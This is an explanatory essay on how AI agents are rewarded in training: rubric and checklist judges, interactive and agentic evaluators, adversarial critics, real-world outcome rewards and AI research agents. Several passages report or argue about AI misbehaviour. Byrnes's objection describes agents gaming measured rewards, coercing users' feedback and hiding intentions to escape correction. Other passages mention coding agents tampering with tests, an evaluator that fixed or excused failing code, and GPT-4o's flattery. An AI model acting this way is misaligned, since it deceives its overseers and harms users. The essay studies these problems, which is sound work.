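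Training without a reward model can still lead to over-optimization, which Rafailov and colleagues found in related methods that train directly on preferences. The labels also record what an engineer thought when writing the next message, so they stay the same even if the code produces a wrong invoice a month later.

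## Rubrics and model judges in place of people

An engineer who replies to a coding assistant usually comments on one thing and doesn't mention the rest. The billing company could get a fuller assessment by writing a rubric, a list of criteria for what it wants, and having a model judge grade every attempt on each criterion. A short rubric for the billing program might look like this.

| Question | Weight |
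|---|---|
| Do customers who stay all month pay the full price? | 0.3 |
| Do customers who leave mid-month pay for the days they used? | 0.3 |
| Does the program keep refunds out of income? | 0.2 |
| Could another engineer follow the code? | 0.2 |

If the judge answers yes or no to each question, the reward can be the total weight of the questions with a yes:

$$R = \sum_c w_c\, v_c$$

Here $w_c$ is the weight of criterion $c$, and $v_c$ is 1 for yes and 0 for no. A program that gets everything right except refunds scores 0.8, and one that charges only full-month customers correctly scores 0.3. A single pass-or-fail verdict would give both 0, so the training signal would be the same for each.

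More questions also reduce the effect of the judge's random errors. If the judge answers one question in ten wrongly, its errors give a reward based on a single question a standard deviation of 0.3. With 25 equally weighted questions, the standard deviation falls to 0.06.

That calculation assumes the errors are independent, but they often aren't. A judge that overlooks a crash at startup may answer yes to every question about invoices. The rubric also can't reward anything its author forgot, such as correct charges for customers who switch plans.

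### Training on checklists

In *CM2*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026) trained agents that talk to a user and call tools such as search engines and databases. These agents sometimes have to ask a clarifying question or suggest an alternative, and no simple test can check whether they did this well.

The researchers began with dialogues that a language model had generated. GPT-5 read each dialogue and wrote a checklist for every turn (one user request and everything the agent does in response). This cost about $0.10 per dialogue, or roughly $800 for the 8,000 dialogues in the reinforcement learning set.

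Each item is a yes-or-no question with a pass condition, examples of failure, a weight and a pointer to the relevant part of the recording. In one dialogue, the agent finds that the payments on a van exceed the user's $500 target. The question is whether the agent proposes a cheaper option instead of writing a caption for the van. The agent passes if it offers at least one way to lower the cost and writes no caption. The item has a weight of 0.2 and counts only after the agent has passed a prerequisite item.

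A small open model then judges new attempts against these checklists. The reward for a dialogue with $L$ turns is the average of its turn scores:

$$R = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L}\sum_c w_{t,c}\, v_{t,c}$$

If the agent satisfies items worth 0.6 in the first turn and 1.0 in the second, it earns 0.8. The user's messages come from the recording, so they can't adapt to what the agent does. If the agent fails an essential item, the attempt ends there, because the next message might no longer make sense.

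Zhang and colleagues chose yes-or-no questions because marks on a scale vary more from one reading to the next. Training can magnify that variation. If eight equally good attempts get marks that differ by a few hundredths, dividing by the marks' tiny standard deviation turns those differences into full-sized advantages. The researchers also left out that division.

They compared three ways of assigning the reward. Crediting each step for the items it satisfied gave the fastest progress at first, but training later collapsed. Crediting each turn gave slower progress and a later collapse. A single reward for the whole dialogue gave the slowest progress at first, but the model kept improving, so they used this method for the final model. They attribute these results to finer credit feeding more of the judge's errors directly into the update.

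This fits with Hu and colleagues' step-level progress scores, which came from a program that knew the correct answer. Step rewards are more attractive when each step can be judged reliably.

The training used no real tools, because the dialogues included more than 5,000 of them and building them all would have been expensive. If the agent's call exactly matched one in the recording, it received the recorded answer. Otherwise a language model made up a plausible one. The agent therefore learned from simulated results and a model's judgment of how it responded to them.

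Zhang and colleagues tested the agent on three tool-use benchmarks. The table compares it with the same model after imitation learning alone, the same model after further imitation of the 8,000 dialogues, and the model that served as judge.

| Benchmark | Imitation | Further imitation | Checklist rewards | Judge model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench | 18.6 | 18.4 | 26.8 | 32.0 |
| BFCL-V4, multi-turn | 19.4 | 26.8 | 36.5 | 34.3 |
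| BFCL-V4, web search | 14.0 | 13.5 | 27.5 | 20.5 |
| ToolSandbox | 56.2 | 55.3 | 68.2 | 65.2 |

Training the agent to imitate the same dialogues helped much less, so the gain wasn't simply due to more data. The agent also scored higher than its judge on every benchmark except τ²-Bench, so a judge can evidently help train a model to do tasks better than the judge itself can. But this judge used checklists from GPT-5, a much stronger model, so some of GPT-5's knowledge reached the agent through them.

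The weaker result on τ²-Bench matters for long tasks because the benchmark can require 200 turns and more than 30,000 tokens, while training stopped at 30 turns and 10,000 tokens. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained a stronger starting model on 5,000 dialogues resembling the benchmark. The model's score rose from 32.0 to 41.4, compared with 32.8 for imitation. It also improved on telecom tasks, which those dialogues didn't cover.

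However, none of these comparisons includes an agent trained with a single overall verdict from the same judge as its reward. The results therefore show that training on checklists works, but not how much of the benefit comes from splitting the verdict into items.

### Good rankings and poor comparisons

Before training a system on a judge's scores, a developer can check how closely they agree with people's. *The Verification Horizon* describes this check for web pages, which can run without errors and still look bad. The pages came from eight models and 671 tasks. Each task had a checklist of about 26 items, more than a third of them on whether features worked. The judge read the source code, looked at screenshots and scored each item from 0 to 10.

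The judge ranked the eight models much as people did. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings was 0.81 with Qwen3.7-Plus as the judge and 0.91 with Qwen3.6-Max, where 1 means the rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. A second correlation in the results implies that Qwen3.7-Plus put 24 of the 28 pairs of models in the same order as people did, and Qwen3.6-Max put 25.

Across 15,698 single comparisons, agreement was only 34% to 41%. The Qwen team doesn't define the measure or explain how it counts ties, so these figures don't show whether the judge did better or worse than chance. If a tie counts as disagreement, a score of 40% could come from a judge that gives equal marks in half the comparisons and picks the right page in 80% of the others, or from one that never gives equal marks and is usually wrong.

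Some evidence suggests that ties matter. A stricter prompt spread the judges' marks more widely, which should produce fewer ties, and agreement rose by one to two percentage points while the ranking stayed the same. But without the number of ties, these figures don't show how often the judges preferred the wrong page.

A judge can rank models well even if it is unreliable on single pages, because a ranking averages over many tasks. Suppose it picks the better model's page only 55% of the time and never gives a tie. Over 671 independent tasks, there is a more than 99% chance that it would pick the better model's page on most of them.

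Training depends on the judge's individual comparisons. GRPO compares several attempts by one model at the same task, and these attempts are probably closer in quality than pages by eight different models. The correlations of 0.81 and 0.91 therefore support using the judge to compare finished models, but they are weak evidence that it would work as a reward.

Training can work even when the judge makes many mistakes. The judge that Yao and colleagues used ranked only 60.9% of pairs correctly, and their model still improved. A consistent preference for something irrelevant would do more harm than random errors, but a correlation across eight models may not reveal that bias, especially if none of the models were trained against the judge.

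### What operating the page adds

Suppose the billing company also wants a page where customers can download their invoices. A screenshot shows a download button, and the code appears to contain a function for it. A judge given only the screenshot and the code may mark the feature as working even if the button does nothing. A static screenshot also can't show a menu that opens only after a click.

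The Qwen team therefore built a three-stage judge that operates the page. First, a model reads a description of the page and writes a complete list of actions, such as clicking a button or filling in a form. A program then carries out the actions in a real browser and records what happens. Finally, a judge model grades the source code and frames from the recording against the rubric.

Planning all the actions at once takes less compute than having an agent choose each one after seeing the last result, and it avoids errors that build up from step to step. But the judge can't investigate anything unexpected. If a download button opens a form that the plan didn't include, the judge may never check whether the form works.

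The team used this judge for reinforcement learning and compared it with two judges that saw only static evidence. With the static judges, the model learned to get higher marks by writing longer and longer styling and program code. With the interactive judge, code length stayed stable and scores on test tasks were higher.

The team's explanation is that the interactive judge rewards what the page does, so extra code earns nothing unless it changes the page's behaviour. This is plausible, but the judge also received the source code, so it could still have rewarded length to some extent. Running the page gave the judge evidence of its behaviour, which the model couldn't improve just by writing more code.

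The team also had a model build four pages per task, kept the one the interactive judge preferred, and trained the model on the chosen pages. Its score in a human evaluation rose from 78 to 84, and its rating on an automatic benchmark rose from 1509 to 1545. The team didn't compare this with training on pages chosen at random or by a static judge, so some of the gain may come from the extra training rather than the choice of pages.

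The automatic rating is also somewhat noisy, with a standard deviation of up to about 11 points when the team repeated parts of the process for the same model. The difference between two such ratings would then have a standard deviation of about 16 points, so a 36-point gain is probably real but not certain.

Giving the action planner the checklist raised the average ratings of both tested models by about 15 points, perhaps because the planner had previously failed to try some features that worked. A judge that operates the page can still wrongly fail a working feature by clicking in the wrong places.

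### An evaluator for whole programs

A short list of clicks can't cover all the functions of a complete program, so the evaluator needs to decide what to test as it goes. The Qwen team used an agent as the evaluator and gave it a specification and a program that another model had written. The agent turned the specification into a checklist, examined the program, and reported the share of items that passed and an overall mark.

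The team compared the evaluator's marks with the results of unit tests from the original software projects, on 104 tasks with up to four programs each. The evaluator made several kinds of mistakes, and the team rewrote its instructions to correct them. In the table, the loss is the average difference in unit-test score between the best program and the one the evaluator chose.

| Version | What the new instructions addressed | Chose the best program | Average loss |
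|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reading code without running it | 57.9% | 0.086 |
| 2 | Testing functions but not the whole program | 63.9% | 0.088 |
| 3 | Repairing code or excusing its failures | 62.4% | 0.081 |
| 4 | Reading far more code than necessary | 67.4% | 0.089 |
| 5 | Remaining mistakes, with many more rules | 59.6% | 0.098 |

An evaluator that only reads code tends to accept anything that looks plausible, including a function that returns the wrong amount. Testing functions separately catches some of these errors, but the program may still fail to start because two of its parts conflict. The evaluator sometimes fixed a bug before grading the program, or ran the tests that came with the program instead of writing its own. When a test failed, it sometimes argued that the program's behaviour was acceptable.

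The team concludes that moderately detailed instructions help, while too many rules overwhelm the evaluator. The evidence for this is limited. The rise from 57.9% to 67.4% amounts to about ten tasks, and in a later comparison, apparently with the same model and the same fourth version, the evaluator chose the best program only 62.6% of the time. The drop after the fifth version could therefore be partly chance. With the fifth version, the evaluator also ordered all the programs for a task almost as well as with the fourth.

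The average loss didn't improve between the first version and the fourth either. The evaluator chose the best program more often, but its wrong choices became worse, with an average loss of about 0.27 instead of 0.20. A developer who wants one good program per task would have gained nothing on average from the three rewrites.

Changing the model helped more. With the fourth version of the instructions, Claude Opus 4.7 chose the best program 70.4% of the time, with an average loss of 0.052. But the programs it marked 8 or higher, the intended passing mark, averaged only 0.615 on the unit tests. Some of the tests may have been unfair, but an evaluator that accepts such programs probably gives many false passes.

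These experiments also do not settle whether many small verdicts work better than one overall mark. For the first three versions, the share of checklist items followed the unit tests more closely than the overall mark did, and its correlation of 0.62 with the second version was the highest of all. The overall mark followed the tests more closely only for the fourth and fifth versions, although *The Verification Horizon* reports this result without limiting it to those two.

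The results don't measure how much running the program helped, because the first version in the table already included an instruction for the evaluator to run it. The recorded mistakes are still a good reason to run it.

The team then used an evaluator to select training examples. One model wrote complete programs and graded them, and a second model trained on 9,139 attempts that scored at least 8. This raised the second model's benchmark score from 11.4 to 23.5. Training on the same number of randomly chosen attempts raised it to 21.6, and training for longer on all 19,050 attempts raised it to 24.8. Most of the improvement therefore didn't depend on the evaluator. Selecting examples with it appeared to add 1.9 points, which is less than some of the changes between successive checkpoints of the same run.

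### A critic that looks for the weakest claim

An evaluator that tests every item on a long checklist spends most of its effort checking things that are right. A weighted sum also lets good work in one place offset a serious fault in another. Under the rubric for the billing program, for example, an attempt can earn 0.7 even if it overcharges every customer who leaves mid-month.

A stricter standard is that the work must meet every criterion, which means that its weakest point must pass. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RLAC*, train a second model, called the critic, to find that weakest point. An outside validator then checks only what the critic has picked. The goal is

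$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\kappa}\;\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi,\;c\sim\kappa(a)}\,[R(a,c)]$$

where $\pi$ is the model that produces the work $a$, $\kappa$ is the critic, and $R(a,c)$ is 1 if the work meets criterion $c$ and 0 otherwise. The critic earns a reward when the validator confirms a fault, and the model earns one when the criticism fails. Both keep learning, so the critic has to look for new faults as the model corrects old ones.

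One experiment used short biographies. An eight-sentence biography contains about 30 factual claims, so checking them all against Wikipedia takes about 30 calls to the validator. In practice, the critic picked four suspect claims per biography rather than one. The validator first confirmed that each claim appeared in the biography, since the critic could otherwise earn rewards by inventing errors.

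A few well-chosen checks can find most faulty texts. Suppose three of a text's 30 claims are wrong. Four claims picked at random would include at least one wrong claim 36% of the time. If the critic picks the four claims instead, and each pick independently has a 40% chance of being wrong, they would include an error 87% of the time.

The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B on eight-sentence biographies. Accuracy is the share of factual claims that the checker accepted.

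| Training method | Accuracy | Checks during training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.3% | – |
| General reward model | 72.3% | – |
| Check every claim | 86.7% | 438,949 |
| Check claims chosen by the critic | 88.9% | 76,800 |

The critic reduced the number of checks by a factor of 5.7, compared with 4.4 for four-sentence biographies, so the reduction grew with the length of the text. These counts exclude the computation needed to train and run the critic. The same fact-checking system supplied both the training signal and the final scores, so if a model learned to make errors that the system misses, its scores would overstate its accuracy.

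Replacing the validator's verdicts with random ones lowered a smaller model's accuracy to slightly below its starting point. Although the critic selects what to check, training still needs a reliable source of verdicts on whether the critic found anything.

Wu and colleagues also tested a critic that stayed fixed while the model learned, a kind of comparison missing from the Qwen team's experiment with an updated monitor. With the fixed critic, the smaller model reached 82.5% accuracy, slightly more than the 81.7% it reached with the learning critic, but it did so by making fewer claims. Its biographies contained 17.8 correct claims on average, down from 19.6 before training, whereas training with the learning critic raised the number to 21.6.

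In a second experiment, the critic wrote test inputs for programming problems. One program was supposed to resize a drawing, but it returned an empty canvas of the new size. Before training, the critic tested it on an empty canvas, which could not reveal the mistake. After training, the critic used a filled canvas, where the drawing should have survived.

Training with the critic raised the model's average score on coding benchmarks from 55.1 to 56.6, compared with 55.9 for training on the existing tests. It ran 97.5% fewer tests (192,000 instead of 7.86 million), but it also used only about 2,000 problems instead of 22,000, so the reduction per problem was closer to a factor of four. Tests of short programs take little compute anyway, so the greater advantage is that the critic can come up with cases missing from the test suite.

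For the billing program, a critic might propose a test case in which a customer switches plans on the 10th. The validator would still need the correct charge for that customer. In the programming experiment, the validator got the expected output by running a solution that the same model had written before this training and that had passed the existing tests. Using GPT-4o's solutions instead gave almost the same average score, 56.5. If the billing company's reference program made the same mistake as the agent, their outputs would match and the critic would get no reward for a good test case.

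Faults are also much easier to find in an eight-sentence biography or a short program than in a 500-step project, where the critic may have to recognize that a harmless-looking decision at step 5 will cause trouble at step 450. Reducing the number of checks would help most in long projects, because each check may require running the whole program, but nobody has shown that a critic can choose well which checks to run.

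## Rewards measured in the real world, where results are slow or costly

Even with a rubric or a critic, someone has to decide beforehand what a good billing program looks like. The company could instead use the program to send a month's invoices to real customers and base the agent's reward on how many customers dispute their bills. That signal would be grounded in the consequences of the agent's work, but it would take a month to arrive.

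### Why raters might limit an agent

Silver and Sutton argue that agents can go far beyond existing human knowledge only if their rewards come from measured consequences. In their view, human judgment limits an agent's performance because experts rate what the agent did, or proposes to do, before anyone knows how it turns out. Experts can't give a high rating to a strategy whose merits they don't see. Training makes highly rated behaviour more common, so the agent abandons a strategy that experts underrate, even if it would have worked better than anything they recommend.

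A measurement is not limited by what experts expect, since a test can show that an alloy is strong even if no metallurgist predicted it. Silver and Sutton's main example is AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go from the results of games against itself and found strategies that changed how people play. They also argue that an agent trained on expert answers 300 years ago might have reasoned in Newtonian terms, and that getting beyond Newton took experiments rather than more expert approval.

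However, the fact that experts miss some good strategies doesn't show that their judgment puts a fixed ceiling on an agent's performance. People can often recognize good work that they couldn't have produced, and the agent that Zhang and colleagues trained on checklists outscored its own judge on most benchmarks. The limit is what raters can recognize, and it rises when they get better evidence, such as test results. Silver and Sutton claim only that advance judgment "usually" leads to a ceiling.

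AlphaZero also had an advantage that few real tasks offer. The rules of chess define winning, so the measurement and the goal were the same. In billing, by contrast, a low number of disputes is only part of what the company wants.

### Letting users choose what to measure

An agent that pursues a single measured quantity can't serve users who want different things. Silver and Sutton therefore propose a reward that a neural network computes from the agent's interactions with the user and the environment. If a user asks to get fitter, the network might combine three measurements:

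$$r = w_1 \cdot \text{steps} + w_2 \cdot \text{sleep} - w_3 \cdot \text{resting heart rate}$$

If the user asks to learn Spanish, it might use exam results instead.

Learning then happens at two levels. The agent learns to raise $r$, while the weights $w$ change with the user's satisfaction. For example, if the user complains of exhaustion after a month of ever longer walks, $w_1$ goes down and $w_2$ goes up. If a tracker reports every minute and the user comments once a week, there are about 10,000 readings per comment, so a small amount of human feedback could direct a large amount of learning.

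Silver and Sutton expect the same process to correct badly chosen goals. If an agent told to make paperclips began to alarm people, the reward would change in response to their concern before the agent used up the Earth's resources. They add that nothing guarantees perfect alignment.

### Byrnes's objection

Byrnes (2025) agrees in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that learning from experience will produce very capable agents. He works on the safety of such agents and expects this scheme to make them dangerous.

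Each measurement can rise without the user getting what they wanted. The agent could attach the step counter to a paint shaker, drug the user to increase their sleep, or bribe whoever administers the Spanish exam. Including the user's satisfaction in the reward doesn't solve the problem, because the agent could force the user to give positive feedback.

Byrnes argues that adjusting the weights on a reward's measurements doesn't help if every possible combination rewards something harmful. He calls the choice of 100 such weights "a 100-dimensional snake pit". Developers can correct a bad reward as long as they can switch the agent off and try again. But an agent that plans well enough would anticipate the correction and hide its intentions until nobody could stop it.

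Byrnes's deeper objection is that Silver and Sutton specify no reward function that would make an agent care about people. Humans seem to have one in their innate social drives, but nobody knows how it works. Language models learn much of their considerate behaviour by imitating human text, but an agent that learned almost everything from rewards would lack that source. The objection therefore applies to today's agents only to the extent that rewards have shaped their behaviour, which Byrnes thinks is small but growing.

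We can see that measurements are proxies without forecasting what future agents will do. A billing agent rewarded for profit can earn more by overcharging customers who don't check their invoices, and one rewarded for a low number of disputes can make the complaint form hard to find. Some coding agents have already done the same sort of thing by tampering with tests or looking up published fixes.

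Byrnes has a weaker case for the claim that every combination of measurements is dangerous. He gives examples rather than a proof, admits that he had to guess at details of the scheme, and thinks a safe reward function probably exists. But Silver and Sutton would have to specify a reward function before anyone could test whether it avoids the problem.

Rewards that cover only the next hour would make drastic plans less attractive, but Byrnes points out that they would also prevent the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want. He notes a similar conflict with MONA, which is meant to keep agents from learning the effective but incomprehensible strategies that Silver and Sutton welcome.

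### Twelve rounds a year

Even an ideal measurement is of limited use if it is slow, because the delay limits how many times a year the agent can try something, learn the result and use it to decide what to try next.

| Time until the result | Example | Successive rounds per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | A test suite | 262,800 |
| 9 hours | A long machine-learning run | 973 |
| 1 day | An overnight experiment | 365 |
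| 1 week | A week of laboratory work | 52 |
| 30 days | A month of invoices | 12 |

Running experiments in parallel produces more data per round, but the number of rounds stays the same. If the billing company tries 1,000 versions of its program on separate groups of customers, it gets 1,000 results after 30 days, but it still has only 12 chances a year to act on what it learns. Starting a new trial every day would bring in results daily but wouldn't remove this limit, because each result could influence only trials that begin at least 30 days after the one that produced it.

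A simple model shows how much improvement can be lost by running fewer rounds. Suppose each trial makes one random change to the current program, and the effects of these changes are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Suppose also that the changes conflict, so the company can keep only the best one from each round. The best of eight changes improves the program by 1.42 on average, so 12 rounds of eight trials improve it by about 17. Running all 96 trials at once would improve it by only about 2.5 on average.

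Running 1,000 trials per round instead of eight would raise the year's total from 17 to 39, which is 2.3 times the progress from 125 times as many trials. Parallel trials would achieve much more if the company could combine all the helpful changes from a round. The number of rounds matters most when each result determines what is worth trying next, as it often does in long projects.

Silver and Sutton suggest that slow real-world experiments, such as drug trials, may make AI safer by acting as a "natural brake" on its self-improvement. But this brake would be much weaker for software and much of AI research, where results arrive within minutes or hours.

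### Predicting the result instead of waiting

A simulator or a trained predictor can allow more rounds of training by estimating the results of experiments. Silver and Sutton suggest that agents learn a world model, which predicts the consequences of their actions. A health assistant could predict how recommending a gym would affect a user's sleep, use such predictions to plan, and correct the model when real data arrived. Reinforcement learning has long worked well in simulated games, but Silver and Sutton acknowledge that this success didn't carry over to open-ended problems.

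Even a mediocre predictor can save many experiments. Suppose its predictions correlate at 0.5 with the real results, and both are normally distributed. If it screens 10,000 candidates, the one it ranks highest is on average $0.5 \times 3.85 \approx 1.9$ standard deviations better than a typical candidate. Without the predictor, a laboratory would have to test about 23 candidates to find one that good.

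This works only if the correlation holds among the candidates with the highest predictions. An agent that keeps searching for high predictions will tend to find the predictor's mistakes, just as it would with a reward model, so the laboratory still has to test some of the chosen candidates and retrain the predictor on the results.

Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 used predictions in place of real consequences. Liang and colleagues trained a chatbot using ratings of simulated purchases, and Zhang and colleagues trained an agent using scores for its responses to partly invented tool results. Maimon and colleagues used a predicted program output only to guide the next version of the program, not to train a model.

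All three replaced outcomes that are fairly easy to simulate, such as whether a television has 8K resolution or what a short program prints. They provide little evidence that a model could predict how many customers will dispute next month's invoices.

### Laboratories run by language models

Automated laboratories can speed up real experiments. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes a cycle in which an algorithm chooses the next experiments based on earlier results, machines carry them out, and the new results update the algorithm's model or hypotheses. *AI-Driven De Novo Binder Design*, which covers designing proteins that attach to a chosen target, treats automation as necessary for moving from monthly cycles to weekly or daily ones.

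OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory to make cell-free protein synthesis cheaper. This method uses the protein-making machinery of cells without keeping the cells alive. GPT-5 designed the reaction mixtures, and the laboratory's machines prepared them and measured how much of the test protein each one produced. The protein is fluorescent, so mixtures that produced more of it glowed more brightly.

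*Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* reports making protein at a 40% lower cost per gram than the previous best method, with 27% more protein per litre. R&D World gives the new cost as $422 per gram, which implies the previous best was about $700. GPT-5 interpreted the results and used them to guide its next designs, but they didn't change its weights.

Blotnick reports in *Ginkgo Bioworks' Autonomous Laboratory Driven by OpenAI's GPT-5 Achieves 40% Improvement* that the system tested 36,000 conditions in six iterations, an average of 6,000 per iteration. R&D World reports that this took six months, so the system completed about one iteration a month. A coding agent with a two-minute test suite could get 36,000 results one after another in 50 days.

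OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) calls iteration the bottleneck in much of life science and presents autonomous laboratories as the way to remove it. The project's laboratory seems to have increased the number of experiments per round more than the number of rounds, although setup may have taken part of the project's six months.

Training GPT-5 on the results of so few rounds would also be hard, but a model that reads the results can change its approach after one round.

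The cost reduction doesn't show how much GPT-5 contributed. *Design-driven optimization of low-cost reagent formulations* describes a search that used a conventional statistical design to vary many ingredients at once. The search tested 1,231 formulations and found one that cost about $60 per gram of protein. GPT-5 tested about 29 times as many formulations. The two projects may have counted costs differently, so the $60 isn't directly comparable with GPT-5's $422. A fair test would give GPT-5 and a conventional method the same laboratory, ingredients and number of reactions.

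In *An AI-driven workflow for the accelerated optimization of cell-free protein synthesis* (Khalil, Elsawah and colleagues, 2025), ChatGPT-4 wrote the code for designing the experiments, but a separate active-learning method chose which mixtures to test. Active learning fits a predictive model to the results so far and uses it to pick the most informative experiments. The protein yields therefore updated the predictive model, not ChatGPT-4's weights.

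According to *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering* (2025), most autonomous platforms also can't perceive what is happening during an experiment, which limits them to single objectives and well-defined procedures. The paper presents AutoDNA, a laboratory for work with DNA and RNA that adapts its procedures to the state of its instruments while an experiment is running.

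A physical measurement can produce false passes too. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) recounts that a robotic laboratory called A-Lab made dozens of inorganic compounds, and that other researchers later questioned how it had identified them. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that A-Lab's developers published a correction in January 2026 that revised their claims about the materials' novelty and which syntheses had worked. Identifying the samples required interpreting instrument readings. If a developer had used A-Lab's verdicts as rewards, training would have reinforced any mistakes in that interpretation.

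### Training on live users

A company with many users can measure their reactions within seconds. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then withdrew the update within days because the model had become too flattering and agreeable. OpenAI said it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that its changes had probably weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check.

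Stricter protection against cheating would not have helped if users liked the flattery. Byrnes argues in *Steve Byrnes's Shortform* that flattery, even when it comes from training on live comparisons between versions, is reward hacking only if the average user dislikes it. He guesses that the average user likes quite a lot of it. If he is right, such training gives users what they approve of at the time but may still leave them worse off later.

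Measuring what happens later takes much longer and involves more people. Suppose 2% of customers dispute their invoices under the current billing program, and a new version would lower this to 1.5%. The company needs about 10,800 customers on each version for a month to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Comparing eight versions, as in one group of training attempts, would take about 86,000 customers. If some of the versions are bad, thousands of people get wrong invoices before the company finds out.

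### When experiments run but people judge their worth

AI research can face these delays too, even though its experiments run on computers and often produce results within hours. A result doesn't settle whether the experiment was worth running or whether the conclusion follows. The best evidence of a paper's worth may be whether other researchers build on it, but that can take years, so people have to judge the paper in the meantime.

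Peer reviewers' judgments are noisy. When NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round of reviews.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, used more knowledgeable judges. They gave an agent the central question of an unpublished paper and had researchers who wrote that paper review the result as they would a conference submission. The agent couldn't look up the answer, and the reviewers had already spent months on the same question.

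The researchers did this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, one about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, and the other about detecting when a model for data tables is given data unlike the data it was designed for. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model use and a separate budget for computing. It could use the web, delegate work and request reviews from AI tools.

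The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. The researchers stepped in only to fix a bug in the agent software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. Nine of the 11 collaborators who made predictions beforehand had wrongly expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

The original authors nevertheless rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They criticized the choice of data and experiments, and found the writing hard to follow. In one case, the agent had tried a few signals from inside the model without success, then concluded that no such signal could work. The authors did find some minor results interesting, and the agents' initial hypotheses were similar to their own.

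The agents gave up on good ideas too early. One had planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both dropped their most ambitious hypotheses after small, weak experiments, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking, and the agents reported their negative results openly. The problem was instead poor judgment about what to investigate and when to start over.

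An AI reviewer had warned the agents about many of the same problems. It never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds of revision, but the agents responded mostly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reliable AI reviewer could drive rapid progress through reinforcement learning, but they can't tell whether this one was reliable. Both papers were bad, and it might have rejected good papers too.

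Other systems that automate research have the same weakness. Ding and colleagues examined 24, mostly in computing, and nine of them ran experiments in a closed loop. Only one of these nine had an externally validated check inside the loop, and it predates language-model agents. Seven of the others just reran their experiments mechanically.

Expert review is also expensive as a training signal. Eight attempts at one question, each with the full budget, would cost $24,000 for model use alone, and the experts would need days to review the papers. Even if the attempts ran in parallel and the reviews took no time, six-day projects would allow only about 60 training rounds a year.

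The study covers only two questions. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. A run on one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software had similar problems, so neither the model nor the software alone explains the failure. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test more papers and newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5.

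### Research that no experiment can settle

In an essay on whether AI systems could do alignment research (the study of how to make AI systems behave as intended), the philosopher Carlsmith divides research by how people can evaluate it. Some work only has to improve a number, such as a model's accuracy in predicting text. Ordinary empirical science also requires people to judge whether an experiment was useful and what its results mean. But they can check their interpretations with further experiments, and Carlsmith thinks they have a good record of doing so.

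In conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, people can't test a claim before they have to rely on it. They can only think and argue about it, and they disagree much more persistently than people do in the empirical sciences. Carlsmith considers much of alignment research empirical, including experiments that look for deception in models. He considers it more conceptual to work out how a future system might escape control, or whether the overall case for its safety holds up.

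He is therefore more optimistic about automating the empirical part. The questions in the study by Kirgis and colleagues were empirical, and the agents still failed at them. But his optimism is about whether people can evaluate the work, and here the authors could, rating their confidence in their reviews at 4 and 5 out of 5. The study does show that evaluating even empirical research may require the few people who know the question best.

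Carlsmith proposes using automated empirical research to improve the evaluation of conceptual work. AI systems could run large numbers of experiments on methods that help people judge arguments, such as debates between models, and on ways to detect whether a model is being honest. He acknowledges that experiments on judging arguments are harder to run in fields like philosophy, where researchers have fewer agreed answers to test a method against.
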